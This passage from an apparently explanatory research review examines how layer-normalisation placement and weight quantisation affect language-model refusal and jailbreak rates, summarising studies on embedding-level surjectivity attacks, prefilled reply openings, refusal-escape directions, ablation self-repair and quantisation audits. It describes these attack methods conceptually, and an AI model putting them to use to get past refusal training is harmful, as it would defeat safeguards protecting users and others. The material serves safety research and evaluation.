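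**The normalised input has a maximum length.** Let c = x − μ be the vector after subtracting the mean. Since ε is positive, σ is greater than ‖c‖/√d, so c/σ is always shorter than √d. Scaling by γ and adding β gives

‖LN(x)‖ ≤ √d · max|γᵢ| + ‖β‖

Call the right-hand side *r*. It is the same for every *x*, however long.

The block's output also has a maximum length. Every input to *f* lies in a closed ball of radius *r*, and a continuous function on a closed ball is bounded, so there is a number *M* such that ‖f(LN(x))‖ ≤ M for every *x*.

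**The problem becomes a search for a fixed point.** We want x + f(LN(x)) = y. Moving the block's output to the other side gives x = F(x), where

F(x) = y − f(LN(x))

A vector that F leaves unchanged is therefore an input that produces the target.

By the triangle inequality, ‖F(x)‖ ≤ ‖y‖ + M for every *x*, so F maps the ball of radius R = ‖y‖ + M into itself.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function from a closed ball to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. In one dimension this is easy to see, because a continuous curve that runs from the left side of a square to the right side must meet the diagonal. F is continuous, so it has a fixed point *x\**. This input satisfies *x\** + f(LN(*x\**)) = y, which completes the proof.

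Intuitively, the block can push the residual stream only a limited distance, while the input can start anywhere, so some starting point will compensate for whatever the block adds.

The argument does not depend on how training chose the weights, so safety training cannot remove the property. The argument also applies to RMSNorm, to whole sequences, and to a stack of blocks, since each block can produce whatever input the next one needs. The placement of normalisation matters because Jiang and Haghtalab also show that attention and common two-layer MLPs are not guaranteed to have the property on their own. Both components gain that guarantee when pre-norm limits their input and the residual stream carries the original vector past them.

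A single Peri-LN block also has the property, since *f* can include the second normalisation. The full Peri-LN recipe doesn't, because it normalises the embeddings before the first block. This limits the stream's starting values, and each block then adds a limited amount, so the stream that leaves the last block cannot be arbitrarily large.

### What surjectivity means for jailbreaks

The theorem assumes that an attacker can freely choose the embedding vector at every position, but a typed prompt can use only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary. There are finitely many prompts of a given length but a continuum of possible outputs, so typed prompts cannot reach them all. Generation restricts the attacker further, because the model's own tokens become part of the input as the reply grows. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that, for these reasons, their result doesn't directly cover prompt-based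 attacks.

Researchers tried the idea on GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. With suitable input embeddings, the model's last layer decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 *New York Times* article, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training. They conclude that producing a sentence doesn't prove that a model memorised it, at least when someone can manipulate the input outside its normal range.

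The danger in this example is also limited, because an attacker must already know the text they want to make the model output. The method therefore doesn't help somebody who wants instructions they don't have. The paper describes an important exception, in which the attacker forces only the opening of a reply, such as "Sure, the answer is", and lets the model supply the rest. The prefilling experiments by Qi and colleagues show why a few opening words can be enough.

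Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but it doesn't provide a practical way to find the input, and the search could be intractable in the worst case. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that an attacker doesn't need to succeed in the worst case, and that the number of working jailbreaks suggests computation is rarely the obstacle. That is a fair point about jailbreaks, but the evidence comes from attacks that people found by other means. Surjectivity by itself implies very little about danger, since a network that copied its input would also be surjective.

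Post-norm restricts the range of a block's output, but the vectors it excludes need not be the harmful ones. Before the scale and shift, every vector that leaves a post-norm block has a mean of zero and a length of about √d, which rules out most vectors. The paper explicitly makes no claim that a model without surjectivity, meaning one with outputs that no input can produce, is harder to jailbreak. It also proves that a simple post-norm block, an MLP without shift terms, can produce every vector within the restricted range for almost every choice of weights. Whether the same holds for a stack of such blocks is an open question.

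Another reason not to count the restricted range as protection is that pre-norm models such as Llama 3 apply a final normalisation layer before they compute token scores. The matrix that computes the scores therefore receives vectors from a restricted range under either placement. Pre-norm leaves the length of the final residual stream unrestricted, but that length has almost no effect on which token scores highest.

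### Self-repair

Normalisation also affects how researchers find out which parts of a model matter. A common method is ablation, removing or replacing one component's output and observing how the model's behaviour changes. If removing a component stopped a model from refusing, that would be evidence that the component helped to cause refusals. But the rest of the model may partly make up for the loss.

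Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied this effect in attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention block. A head's direct effect is the amount its output contributes to the score, or logit, of the correct next token through the final matrix, ignoring any influence on later components. When they replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, the logit often fell by less than the direct effect that was lost, a result they call self-repair. It occurred in several model families on ordinary text, though the amount varied greatly from one token to the next.

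They had expected later attention heads and MLPs to account for nearly all of it. But even with every later component frozen, the final normalisation layer recovered a noticeable part of the logit. We can derive the effect in a few lines. Let *S* be the factor by which the final layer divides the residual stream before the ablation, and *S′* the factor afterwards. Let ΔDE be the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old factor. If normalisation didn't adapt, the new logit would be logit + ΔDE. Since the layer now divides by *S′* instead of *S*, the new logit is

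(S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

Subtracting the original logit gives Rushing and Nanda's formula for the change:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shrinks the stream so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5. Although the stream shrank by only about 2%, the rescaling offsets more than half of the loss of the head's contribution because it applies to everything else that supports the same token.

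Removing a component that favours the correct token usually shrinks the stream, because such components tend to point in similar directions and so add to its length. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, Rushing and Nanda ablated one head over a million tokens and examined the 2% where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 on 90.66% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from unrelated text, on 98.75% when they used its average output, and on all of them when they used zeros.

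Normalisation's overall share of self-repair is much less certain. The paper's introduction puts it at "possibly 30%", but the detailed calculation divides the repair by the head's direct effect, not by total self-repair. It also counts results below 0% as 0% and those above 100% as 100%, because the raw ratios were too erratic to average. The authors advise readers to treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measurement. Some of the remaining repair comes from MLP neurons that normally counteract the head and stop doing so when it is removed.

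Self-repair could mislead safety researchers, who might remove a component that contributes to refusal, see little change, and wrongly dismiss it. Rushing and Nanda suggest holding the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation, or not replacing the component's output with zeros, which disturbs the stream's size the most. They measured self-repair in next-token prediction on ordinary text, so how strongly it affects refusals is unknown.

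### Models with the normalisation taken out

Researchers can study normalisation more easily by comparing a model with and without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, produced such pairs from all four sizes of GPT-2, which range from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. They replaced the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed average taken over many tokens. This turns each LayerNorm into a linear operation that no longer adapts to the size of its input.

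Replacing every LayerNorm layer at once damaged the model beyond repair, so the team replaced them one at a time and trained the model briefly after each change, for 300 to 800 steps in total. They also added a training penalty for differences in the residual stream's size between positions. As a control, they trained copies of the model for the same number of steps with LayerNorm left in place.

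The models still worked well without LayerNorm. On held-out web text, the largest one had a next-token prediction loss of 2.5052 without it and 2.4799 with it (lower is better). That is about 2.6% more uncertainty per token, and longer training didn't close the gap. LayerNorm therefore contributes little to ordinary prediction once training is over, at least in GPT-2.

On The Pile, a large and varied text collection, the largest model without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.44 for the original GPT-2 of that size. The medians were close, at 1.09 and 1.01, so a very small number of sequences caused almost all of the difference. When the team filtered out sequences with tokens that never appear in the web text used for training, such as certain control characters, the average fell to 2.40. A model without normalisation can evidently fail badly on rare inputs while appearing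 normal on nearly all others. This matters for safety because jailbreaks are often unusual inputs too, and an average over ordinary text would not show how the model handles them.

The altered models also confirm part of the explanation for self-repair. Researchers often estimate a head's direct effect by assuming that the final normalisation factor stays the same when they remove the head. Baroni and colleagues found that in the original small GPT-2, this estimate was off by an average of 49% of the true effect. Without LayerNorm the error was exactly zero, as it must be when the factor is constant. In the example above, S/S′ would be 1 and the final layer would pass on the full loss of 0.5.

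Removing LayerNorm also breaks the proof of surjectivity, because the linear operation that replaces it doesn't limit the size of the block's input. This doesn't make the model safer, for the same reason that post-norm's restricted range doesn't. Experiments on these models can't settle whether removing LayerNorm affects safety, because GPT-2 is a base model that was never trained to refuse requests.

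### Refusal-escape directions

In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) make the most direct attempt to connect normalisation with jailbreaks. They treat a jailbreak as a gradual change in the prompt's embeddings, from a harmful request that the model refuses to a version that it answers. A refusal-escape direction is a small change that moves the model towards answering without altering how it represents the request's harmful meaning.

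To make this precise, let *Y* be a direction in the model's final activations that separates answering from refusing. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives that describes how those activations respond to small changes in the input. Then JᵀY is the input change that moves the model towards answering most quickly. Chen's team assume that, near a harmful request, a limited set of input directions *U* affects the harmful meaning. Removing the part of JᵀY that lies in *U* leaves the refusal-escape direction:

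R = JᵀY − (the part of JᵀY in U)

If R is zero, no small change can shift refusal without changing the meaning. The paper shows that R is exactly the sum of contributions from normalisation, attention, the MLPs, the residual connections and a "terminal source". The terminal source is the part of the answer-or-refuse direction at the end of the network that harmful meaning doesn't account for.

A two-number example shows how normalisation can contribute. Suppose that harmful meaning varies along the direction (1, 1), and that the scale γ doubles the first entry and leaves the second unchanged. If we ignore the division by length, scaling turns the meaning direction into (2, 1). Suppose also that refusal depends only on this new direction. Changing the input by (1, −1) doesn't affect the meaning, because (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1). But scaling turns this change into (2, −1), whose dot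 product with (2, 1) is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3, so refusal shifts even though the meaning stays the same.

Chen and colleagues derive the general condition under which LayerNorm or RMSNorm contributes nothing. Roughly, when the meaning directions are carried forward through the layer and the part of the refusal signal that matches them is carried back, the result must lie among the original meaning directions. If the condition fails anywhere in the region they consider, the contribution is nonzero at inputs arbitrarily close to every point of that region. Because the normalisation formula is fixed, the attention blocks and MLPs would have to either produce surrounding activations that satisfy the condition or cancel the contribution elsewhere.

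The paper then argues that such a cancellation can conflict with usefulness, because the same blocks must also handle harmless requests. Its theorem shows that no single set of weights can meet both demands exactly if they require different functions. The paper doesn't prove that they do in any actual model. A defence might also work with a small but nonzero R, which the theorem doesn't cover.

The experiments used five chat models, two from the Qwen3 family, two from Gemma 3 and one from Llama 3.1. For each model and each of five jailbreak methods, the dataset had 100 pairs of a refused harmful prompt and a successful jailbreak based on it. One test added blank placeholder positions to the harmful prompts to match the length of the jailbreaks. All five sources then contributed visibly to R, with the terminal source the largest and most consistent. Another test moved step by step from each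 harmful prompt to its jailbreak. The terminal source again contributed consistently towards answering, while the contributions from normalisation and the other sources were more scattered.

The measurements depend heavily on how the authors chose their reference directions. They defined the answer-or-refuse direction by comparing each jailbreak with its own harmful prompt, and harmful meaning as whatever affected that direction at the original prompt. This makes R zero at the original prompt by construction, so the finding that R appears once the prompt has extra positions is partly a result of the set-up. The authors didn't compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones or test whether reducing R prevents jailbreaks, and they list both as future work.

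They also did not remove or move a normalisation layer. Gemma 3 has two more normalisation layers per transformer layer than the other models, placed after attention and after the MLP much as in Peri-LN, but the analysis adds their contributions to the normalisation total. The results across models are weak evidence that these extra layers make a difference. Many jailbreaks of the Qwen3 models succeeded within the first 5% of the path from harmful prompt to jailbreak, while those of Gemma 3 typically needed 20% to 60%. But Llama 3.1, which has ordinary pre-norm, also needed 20% to 60%. The models come from different developers, and their different safety training could easily explain the gap.

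### Placement and refusal

None of these five papers compares refusal or jailbreak rates between placements. The AI Safety Camp posts use LayerNorm as a case study of how a substrate can affect safety, but anyone claiming that its placement matters would have to rely on evidence about the effects of having normalisation at all. Self-repair, the GPT-2 experiments and the refusal-escape derivation are all evidence of this kind. The surjectivity theorem does distinguish between placements, but no one has shown that this distinction is connected to how often a model refuses.

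A direct test would train models that differ only in normalisation placement, give them the same safety training, and run the same harmful and harmless prompts on all of them. It would need several seeds per placement, since the runs by Kim and colleagues varied considerably. It would also have to account for differences in ability, because their post-norm models scored about ten points below the pre-norm ones at the largest size. A weaker model may give fewer harmful answers because it understands fewer requests.

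## How much weight quantisation changes refusal and jailbreak rates

Quantisation rounds the weights of a model that has already been trained, so researchers can give the same prompts to the original model and its quantised copy. Published comparisons range from no measurable change to a 68-point fall in refusals. The results vary partly because quantisation methods round the same weights differently, and partly because the studies use different tests.

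### How each method chooses the stored values

Round-to-nearest is the simplest method. It needs no sample text and treats every weight as equally important. The earlier example with the weights -0.30, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.45 used this method.

GPTQ instead tries to preserve a layer's output. Let W be the original matrix, Ŵ the rounded one, and X the inputs that reach the layer when the model processes some sample text. GPTQ looks for rounded values that keep this error small:

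‖WX − ŴX‖²

It works through the matrix one column at a time. After rounding a column, it adjusts the columns still to come so that they cancel as much of the error as possible. If rounding weight *i* in a row leaves an error *r*, each later weight *j* in that row changes by

r × (H⁻¹)ᵢⱼ / (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, where H = XXᵀ

The matrix H describes how the inputs vary together, and the software adds a small constant to its diagonal so that the inverse exists.

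Suppose two weights, 0.14 and 0.33, multiply inputs that are always equal, and the quantisation levels are 0.1 apart. Round-to-nearest stores 0.10 and 0.30, so their sum drops from 0.47 to 0.40. GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.10, but then adds the missing 0.04 to the second and rounds the resulting 0.37 to 0.40. The sum is now 0.50, which is off by 0.03 instead of 0.07, even though 0.30 was closer to the second weight.

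AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation) starts from the observation that an error in a weight matters more when the weight multiplies a large input. It scales such weights up by a factor *s* before rounding and scales their inputs down by the same factor, which leaves the exact product unchanged:

w × x = (s × w) × (x / s)

If the weight 0.12 from the earlier group, where the levels were 0.05 apart, typically has an input of 10, the exact product is 1.2. Round-to-nearest stores the weight as 0.10, which gives 1.0. With *s* = 2, the weight becomes 0.24, which rounds to 0.25, and the input becomes 5, so the product is 1.25. Doubling the weight halves the largest possible rounding error in the product, if the larger weight doesn't widen the group's range. AWQ measures typical input sizes on sample text, tries several scaling strengths, and keeps the one that best preserves the layer's output.

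GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. In the name Q4_K_M, the 4 is the number of bits for most weights, K stands for a family of rounding schemes, and M means a "medium" mixture in which some sensitive matrices get 6 bits. The 4-bit scheme divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores a 6-bit scale and a 6-bit offset for each block. Every eight blocks share two 16-bit numbers that convert those scales and offsets back to full size. This adds up to 4.5 bits per weight, and the 6-bit matrices brought Kaya's Q4_K_M builds to 5.00 bits per weight.

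None of these methods accounts for refusal. GPTQ and AWQ preserve a layer's output on their sample text, which usually contains few or no harmful requests.

### Eight bits rarely change a rate

Researchers disagreed about the direction of the effect from the start. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison, indicated that compression could either weaken or strengthen refusal, according to a summary in *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026). Also in 2024, Belkhiter and colleagues found quantised models more resistant to complex jailbreaks, as Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues note in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025).

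Later audits mostly agree that 8-bit quantisation has little effect on refusal and harmful-reply rates. Prosvirnin and colleagues put 313 forbidden requests to six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. Converting the models to 8-bit changed the share of harmful replies by between -1.9 and +2.9 percentage points. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that an 8-bit GGUF format changed the refusal rate by at most 2.6 points in four models, according to the main judge. These results match Kaya's finding that 8-bit conversion changed many individual replies but no overall rate. The effect should be small because 8-bit levels are 17 times closer together than 4-bit levels over the same range.

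Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *Q-resafe*. In their tests, harmful instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat and 42.4% of the time on a 4-bit AWQ copy. But they tested the copy at a sampling temperature of 0.95, as a deliberate attack. At that temperature, the instructions succeeded 29.8% of the time on the original, so quantisation raised the rate by 12.6 percentage points.

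The 8-bit copy in that experiment scored 39.1%, so it shows about three-quarters of the rise despite much finer rounding. Gemma 7B's rate followed a similar pattern, rising from 9.4% to 17.9% with 4 bits and to either 15.1% or 17.7% with 8 bits (the paper gives both figures). If rounding caused these increases, they should be much smaller at 8 bits. A difference in software, or chance variation between high-temperature samples, could also explain the results.

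The other three methods in *Q-resafe* fine-tune the model as well as quantising it, and fine-tuning can weaken refusal by itself. When one of these methods, QLoRA, used ten harmful training examples, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 85.3% of requests at 4 bits and 83.2% at 8 bits. With ten harmless examples, the rates were 42.3% and 41.7%. The choice of training examples therefore affected the rate far more than the choice between 4 and 8 bits.

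### Four bits can move refusal in either direction

Kaya found two clear shifts in opposite directions in round-to-nearest 4-bit builds. The first was in the test with eight prefilled tokens and 562 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-3B continued with harmful content 18.0% of the time in the original and 24.2% in the 4-bit copy, an increase of 6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Under Kaya's own labels, which also count harmful answers cut off by the length limit, the increase was 19.4 points, with a much wider interval of 6.0 to 33.4. The other two models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

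In the second test, the models received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote their own opening words. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the prompts, and its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The two differed on 67 prompts, and on 54 of those only the original complied. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the drop in compliance doesn't mean that it had become better at recognising harm. A Q4_K_M build showed no significant shift in either model.

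The effect of quantisation on safety can depend as much on the method as on the model. Kharinaev and colleagues compared several 4-bit methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, using 1,067 safety questions selected for difficulty. QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, barely changed Llama's share of safe replies (93.25%, compared with 93.06% before quantisation) but lowered Mistral's from 84.82% to 76.38%. AWQ lowered Llama's share by 3.6 points and Mistral's by only 1.7. For comparison, erasing Llama's refusal direction lowered its share by 30 points. A later version of the study covers 66 quantised variants and, according to Kaya, still finds no method that is consistently the safest.

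Small samples make some reported shifts hard to interpret. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts from each of several benchmarks. With plain 4-bit integer weights, the model's compliance with deceptive requests rose from 42.67% to 53.67%. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests models should refuse, compliance rose from 14.67% to 19.00%.

We can check whether these differences exceed sampling error. If two rates *p₁* and *p₂* each come from *n* separate prompts, the standard error of their difference is

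√( (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n )

A difference normally has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For the deceptive requests, the standard error is 4.1 points and the threshold is 7.9, so the 11-point rise exceeds it. For SORRY-Bench, the threshold is 6.0 points, so the 4.3-point rise doesn't. The deception result is weaker than it looks, because it is the largest of twelve comparisons in the same table. Its p-value of about 0.007 would narrowly miss the 0.004 required by the strictest correction for twelve tests.

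This calculation is conservative because both builds answered the same prompts. A paired test would use only the prompts whose label changed. The SORRY-Bench difference amounts to 13 prompts, so it would be significant if no more than about 37 of the 300 labels had changed. Agnihotri and colleagues don't report that number. They report a second SORRY-Bench comparison, on 426 prompts with a different judge, in which compliance rose from 35.92% to 44.13%. This 8.2-point rise exceeds its threshold of 6.6 points, which makes a real increase more likely.

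Other 4-bit copies of the same model behaved differently. AWQ lowered Qwen3-4B's compliance on SORRY-Bench by 3.7 points, which is within sampling error. Prosvirnin and colleagues used NF4, a 4-bit format with levels spaced to fit the bell curve that model weights typically follow. In their test, Qwen3-4B gave harmful replies to 4.8% of requests both before and after quantisation. None of their six models became more harmful under NF4.

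*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) gives an example of a model that stops refusing under 4-bit NF4 quantisation, and concludes that compression systematically weakens safety. One example can't support that conclusion, because even 8-bit quantisation changes the labels of some individual responses without changing the overall rate.

### Large losses in AWQ and GPTQ builds

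Kadadekar reports by far the largest drops. The audit covers six models with 1 to about 7 billion weights, in 51 combinations of model and format. Six of these are baselines, 34 are GGUF builds with 2 to 8 bits, and 11 are 4-bit AWQ or GPTQ builds.

In nine builds, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points, while a score for the quality of ordinary answers fell by less than two points or rose. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ builds. The refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B fell by 61.8 points under AWQ and 68.2 under GPTQ, that of the larger Llama-3.2-3B by 22.7 and 20.9, and that of Mistral 7B by 15.9 and 12.3. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, it fell by 55.5 points under GPTQ. The other two were GGUF builds with 2 or 3 bits. By contrast, the refusal rate of Q4_K_M builds, as scored by the judge, never changed by more than 2.7 points in either direction.

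These losses are too large to be explained by sampling error. The changes are multiples of 1/220, which suggests about 220 prompts per build, and with that many prompts the margin of error is at most about 9 points. The choice of judge doesn't explain the losses either. Claude Sonnet 4 relabelled 11,470 items and agreed with the original judge on 89.9% of them, and each of the nine builds stayed in its original category.

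A difference in software is harder to rule out. The GGUF builds ran in llama.cpp, while the AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in separate programs made for those formats. Each model has only one baseline in the set of 51, and it appears to belong to the GGUF series. A drop in an AWQ build could therefore come from the rounding, the program, or the program's chat template. *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), from Banterhearts, a research project whose reports share the paper's sample counts, identifies template differences between programs as a cause of diverging safety results.

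Kadadekar's baselines also differ between models. Each is the 16-bit original where the set includes one, and otherwise the most precise build available, which appears to be 8-bit for two of the six models. Microsoft released Phi-2 without training it to follow instructions or refuse them, so its "refusals" may not reflect safety training at all. The refusal rate also depends heavily on the method used to measure it. For Mistral 7B in Q4_K_M, phrase matching and the judge differed by 65 points. The large losses listed above seem to have been measured by phrase matching, though the judge also found changes of up to 56.8 points under AWQ and 51.4 under GPTQ.

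Other researchers have not found such damage from AWQ. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), 4-bit AWQ left the attack success rate unchanged or lower in seven of nine models. The clearest increase, from 18.5% to 36.0%, was in SmolLM3-3B, which was already the weakest model before quantisation. Mistral 7B lost only 1.7 points under AWQ in the test by Kharinaev's team, compared with 15.9 in Kadadekar's. The two tests used different prompts and possibly different versions of Mistral, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something besides AWQ contributed.

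Some papers assume that quantisation causes large safety losses. *MOMAT* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak defence for small devices, describes quantised models as "far more susceptible to jailbreaks" than their originals. It cites other studies as support, including one by Hong and colleagues, but Prosvirnin and colleagues summarise that study as finding effects in both directions.

### Gibberish that counts as compliance

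A badly damaged model may stop refusing because it can no longer write a coherent reply. A judge that checks only for refusals may count the gibberish as compliance.

Agnihotri and colleagues ran 450 SORRY-Bench requests on Qwen3-1.7B, a smaller relative of their main model. Quantising its weights to 4-bit integers raised measured compliance from 56.67% to 77.56%, but it also lowered the model's score on a programming test from 41.46% to 9.15% and left many replies stuck in loops. When asked for an insult, the quantised model wrote sentence after sentence about not "insinuating" anyone. The share of incoherent replies, defined as those in which more than 30% of three-word sequences were repeats, rose from 3.11% to 42%.

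These percentages correspond to the following numbers of replies:

| | Original | 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Judged compliant | 255 | 349 |
| Judged not compliant | 195 | 101 |
| Incoherent | 14 | 189 |
| Coherent | 436 | 261 |

The copy gave 349 "compliant" replies but only 261 coherent replies in total, so at least 88 of the compliant ones were incoherent. The number of coherent, compliant replies was at least 241 in the original and at most 261 in the copy, so it rose by at most 20 and may have fallen. Coherent refusals dropped from at least 181 to at most 101. The copy lost many refusals, but mostly replaced them with loops rather than usable answers. The repetition check is crude, since a reply can contain something harmful before it starts to loop.

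Quantising a model to 4 bits can have little effect on how often it gives harmful replies. When Prosvirnin and colleagues converted Qwen3-1.7B to the 4-bit format NF4, its share of harmful replies fell from 20.4% to 18.8%.

Human labels show the same problem in a milder form. Kharinaev and colleagues asked five linguists to label replies as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or "error", a category for gibberish and repetition. They tested Llama-3.1-8B with QuIP#, a 2-bit method that stores one code for several weights together. Safe replies fell from 90.59% to 78.81%, a drop of almost 12 points. Unsafe replies rose by only 6.1 points, from 7.36% to 13.45%, and errors accounted for most of the rest of the drop. Counting every reply not labelled safe as unsafe would about double the apparent increase in unsafe replies.

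Quantisation can damage a model so badly that a safety score would be meaningless. Kaya excluded one such copy, a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B, from every analysis. On average, it gave each token of the original model's harmless replies about 11,000 times less probability than the original did. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 125 v3* attributes the improved quality scores of Kadadekar's Llama-3.2-1B builds to degenerate, repetitive output. If that is right, broken text may also explain part of the 62- and 68-point losses in refusal.

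### Temperature, prefilling and language

Quantised models often run with sampling switched on, so Prasad and Pal tested quantisation and temperature together. They ran nine models in FP16, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ at six temperatures from 0 to 1, and a panel of six models judged the roughly 322,000 replies. Temperature affected consistency more than quantisation did. In vulnerable models, the panel's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% at a temperature of 1, even where the average success rate of attacks changed only a little.

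The combined damage from the two settings was generally no greater than the sum of their separate effects, and often less. This agrees with the Llama-2 results in *Q-resafe*, where high-temperature sampling raised the success rate by 29.5 points before any quantisation, and AWQ added 12.6. However, Prasad and Pal's design can't separate the effect of the number of bits from the effect of the method, because all their 8-bit builds used GPTQ and all their 4-bit builds used AWQ.

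The format of the conversation also affects what an audit finds. Park and colleagues (2026) tested GGUF builds of several models with prefilled replies, and according to Kaya, the failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. Prefilling can also hide the effect of quantisation. In Kaya's own tests, the 10-point difference between Llama-3.2-3B and its 4-bit copy disappeared when every reply to the 400 jailbreak prompts had to begin "Sure, here is".

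An audit that uses only English prompts may also miss some of the safety loss from quantisation. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) covers English, Korean and Arabic, and reports larger losses outside English.

### The audits side by side

In the table below, a positive number means the quantised copy complied more, refused less or gave fewer safe replies than the original. The studies use different prompts and judges, so the numbers are only roughly comparable between rows.

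| Audit | Model | Build | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Six models, 1.7 to 9 billion weights | 8-bit | -1.9 to +2.9 |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | 8-bit round-to-nearest | -1.3 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, SORRY-Bench | 8-bit | -1.3 |
| *Q-resafe* | Llama-2-7B, high temperature | 8-bit AWQ | +9.3 |
| Kaya | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks | 4-bit round-to-nearest | -10.3 |
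| Kaya | Qwen2.5-3B, prefilled | 4-bit round-to-nearest | +6.2 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, SORRY-Bench | 4-bit integer | +4.3 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, SORRY-Bench | 4-bit integer | +20.9, largely incoherent |
| Prosvirnin and colleagues | Six models, 1.7 to 9 billion weights | 4-bit NF4 | -2.9 to 0.0 |
| Kadadekar | Six models, 1 to 7 billion weights | Q4_K_M | At most 2.7 either way |
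| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# | +3.6, -0.2, +8.6 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 4-bit AWQ, QUIK, QuIP# | +1.7, +8.4, +5.3 |
| Prasad and Pal | SmolLM3-3B | 4-bit AWQ | +17.5 |
| *Q-resafe* | Llama-2-7B, high temperature | 4-bit AWQ | +12.6 |
| Kadadekar | Llama-3.2-1B | 4-bit AWQ, GPTQ | +61.8, +68.2 |
| Kadadekar | Mistral 7B | 4-bit AWQ, GPTQ | +15.9, +12.3 |
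| Kharinaev and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 2-bit QuIP#, AQLM | +8.8, +4.0 |
| Kharinaev and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 2-bit QuIP#, AQLM | +14.7, +6.9 |

The number of bits is only a rough guide to the risk. 8-bit builds seldom change refusal or jailbreak rates, and all the 2-bit builds in the table became less safe. But results for 4-bit builds span almost the whole range, and a good 2-bit method can do better than a poor 4-bit one. AQLM and QuIP# both store weights in groups, but on Llama-3.1-8B, AQLM lost 4.0 points with 2 bits, while QuIP# lost 8.6 with 4.

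The audits probably disagree about direction partly because the models had different refusal rates before quantisation. A model that already refuses nearly all plain harmful requests has little room to improve, so an audit that uses only those requests may miss an increase in refusals. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45% of Kaya's jailbreaks before quantisation, so its rate could move a long way in either direction. But this can't explain why AWQ does severe damage in one audit and almost none in another, since both tests left plenty of room for losses.

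Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a more general explanation. Their study of sixteen models, as described by Kaya, found that quantisation shrinks decision margins rather than simply adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Narrower margins would make labels easier to flip, but they don't by themselves determine whether the refusal rate will rise or fall.

### Larger models and server formats

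Nearly all these results come from models small enough for a laptop or a single graphics card. Kadadekar warns against applying the findings to models with 13 or 70 billion weights or to frontier systems. Banterhearts extended its tests to models with up to 14.8 billion weights in *Conclusive Report 138-143*, which describes the safety losses below a 3-bit GGUF format as catastrophic. In *the model you audit is not the model you ship*, Ferrara (2026) tested larger models, including the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, for bias but not refusal.

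Companies that serve models from data centres often use 8-bit (FP8) or 4-bit floating-point formats, because recent chips can compute with them directly. All the 8-bit builds in the table used integer formats, so they don't directly show how FP8 affects refusal.

For 4-bit floating-point weights, the best evidence comes from Kaya's MXFP4 builds. Llama-3.2-3B's jailbreak compliance rate fell by 16.0 points in that format, a larger drop than with round-to-nearest integers. Qwen2.5-3B showed no shift in MXFP4, although the integer format had made it more harmful when the opening of its response was prefilled. Both models have only 3 billion weights, and Kaya rounded only the weights, whereas a server may round activations too.

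Research on another kind of quantisation does include large models. During generation, a server stores the results of attention calculations for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to repeat them. This store, the key-value cache, can take up a lot of memory in long conversations, so servers often quantise it even when they don't quantise the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals at a setting that raised its uncertainty about ordinary text by only 3%. The number of bits at which refusals collapsed varied so much between model families that the team found no setting that was safe for all of them.

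Greedy decoding doesn't seem to explain those losses. In a longer version of the paper, the team repeated the test on four models at a temperature of 0.6 with three random seeds. The share of refusals that flipped differed from the greedy result by at most 4.7 percentage points, and that largest difference was a decrease.

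## Why two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently

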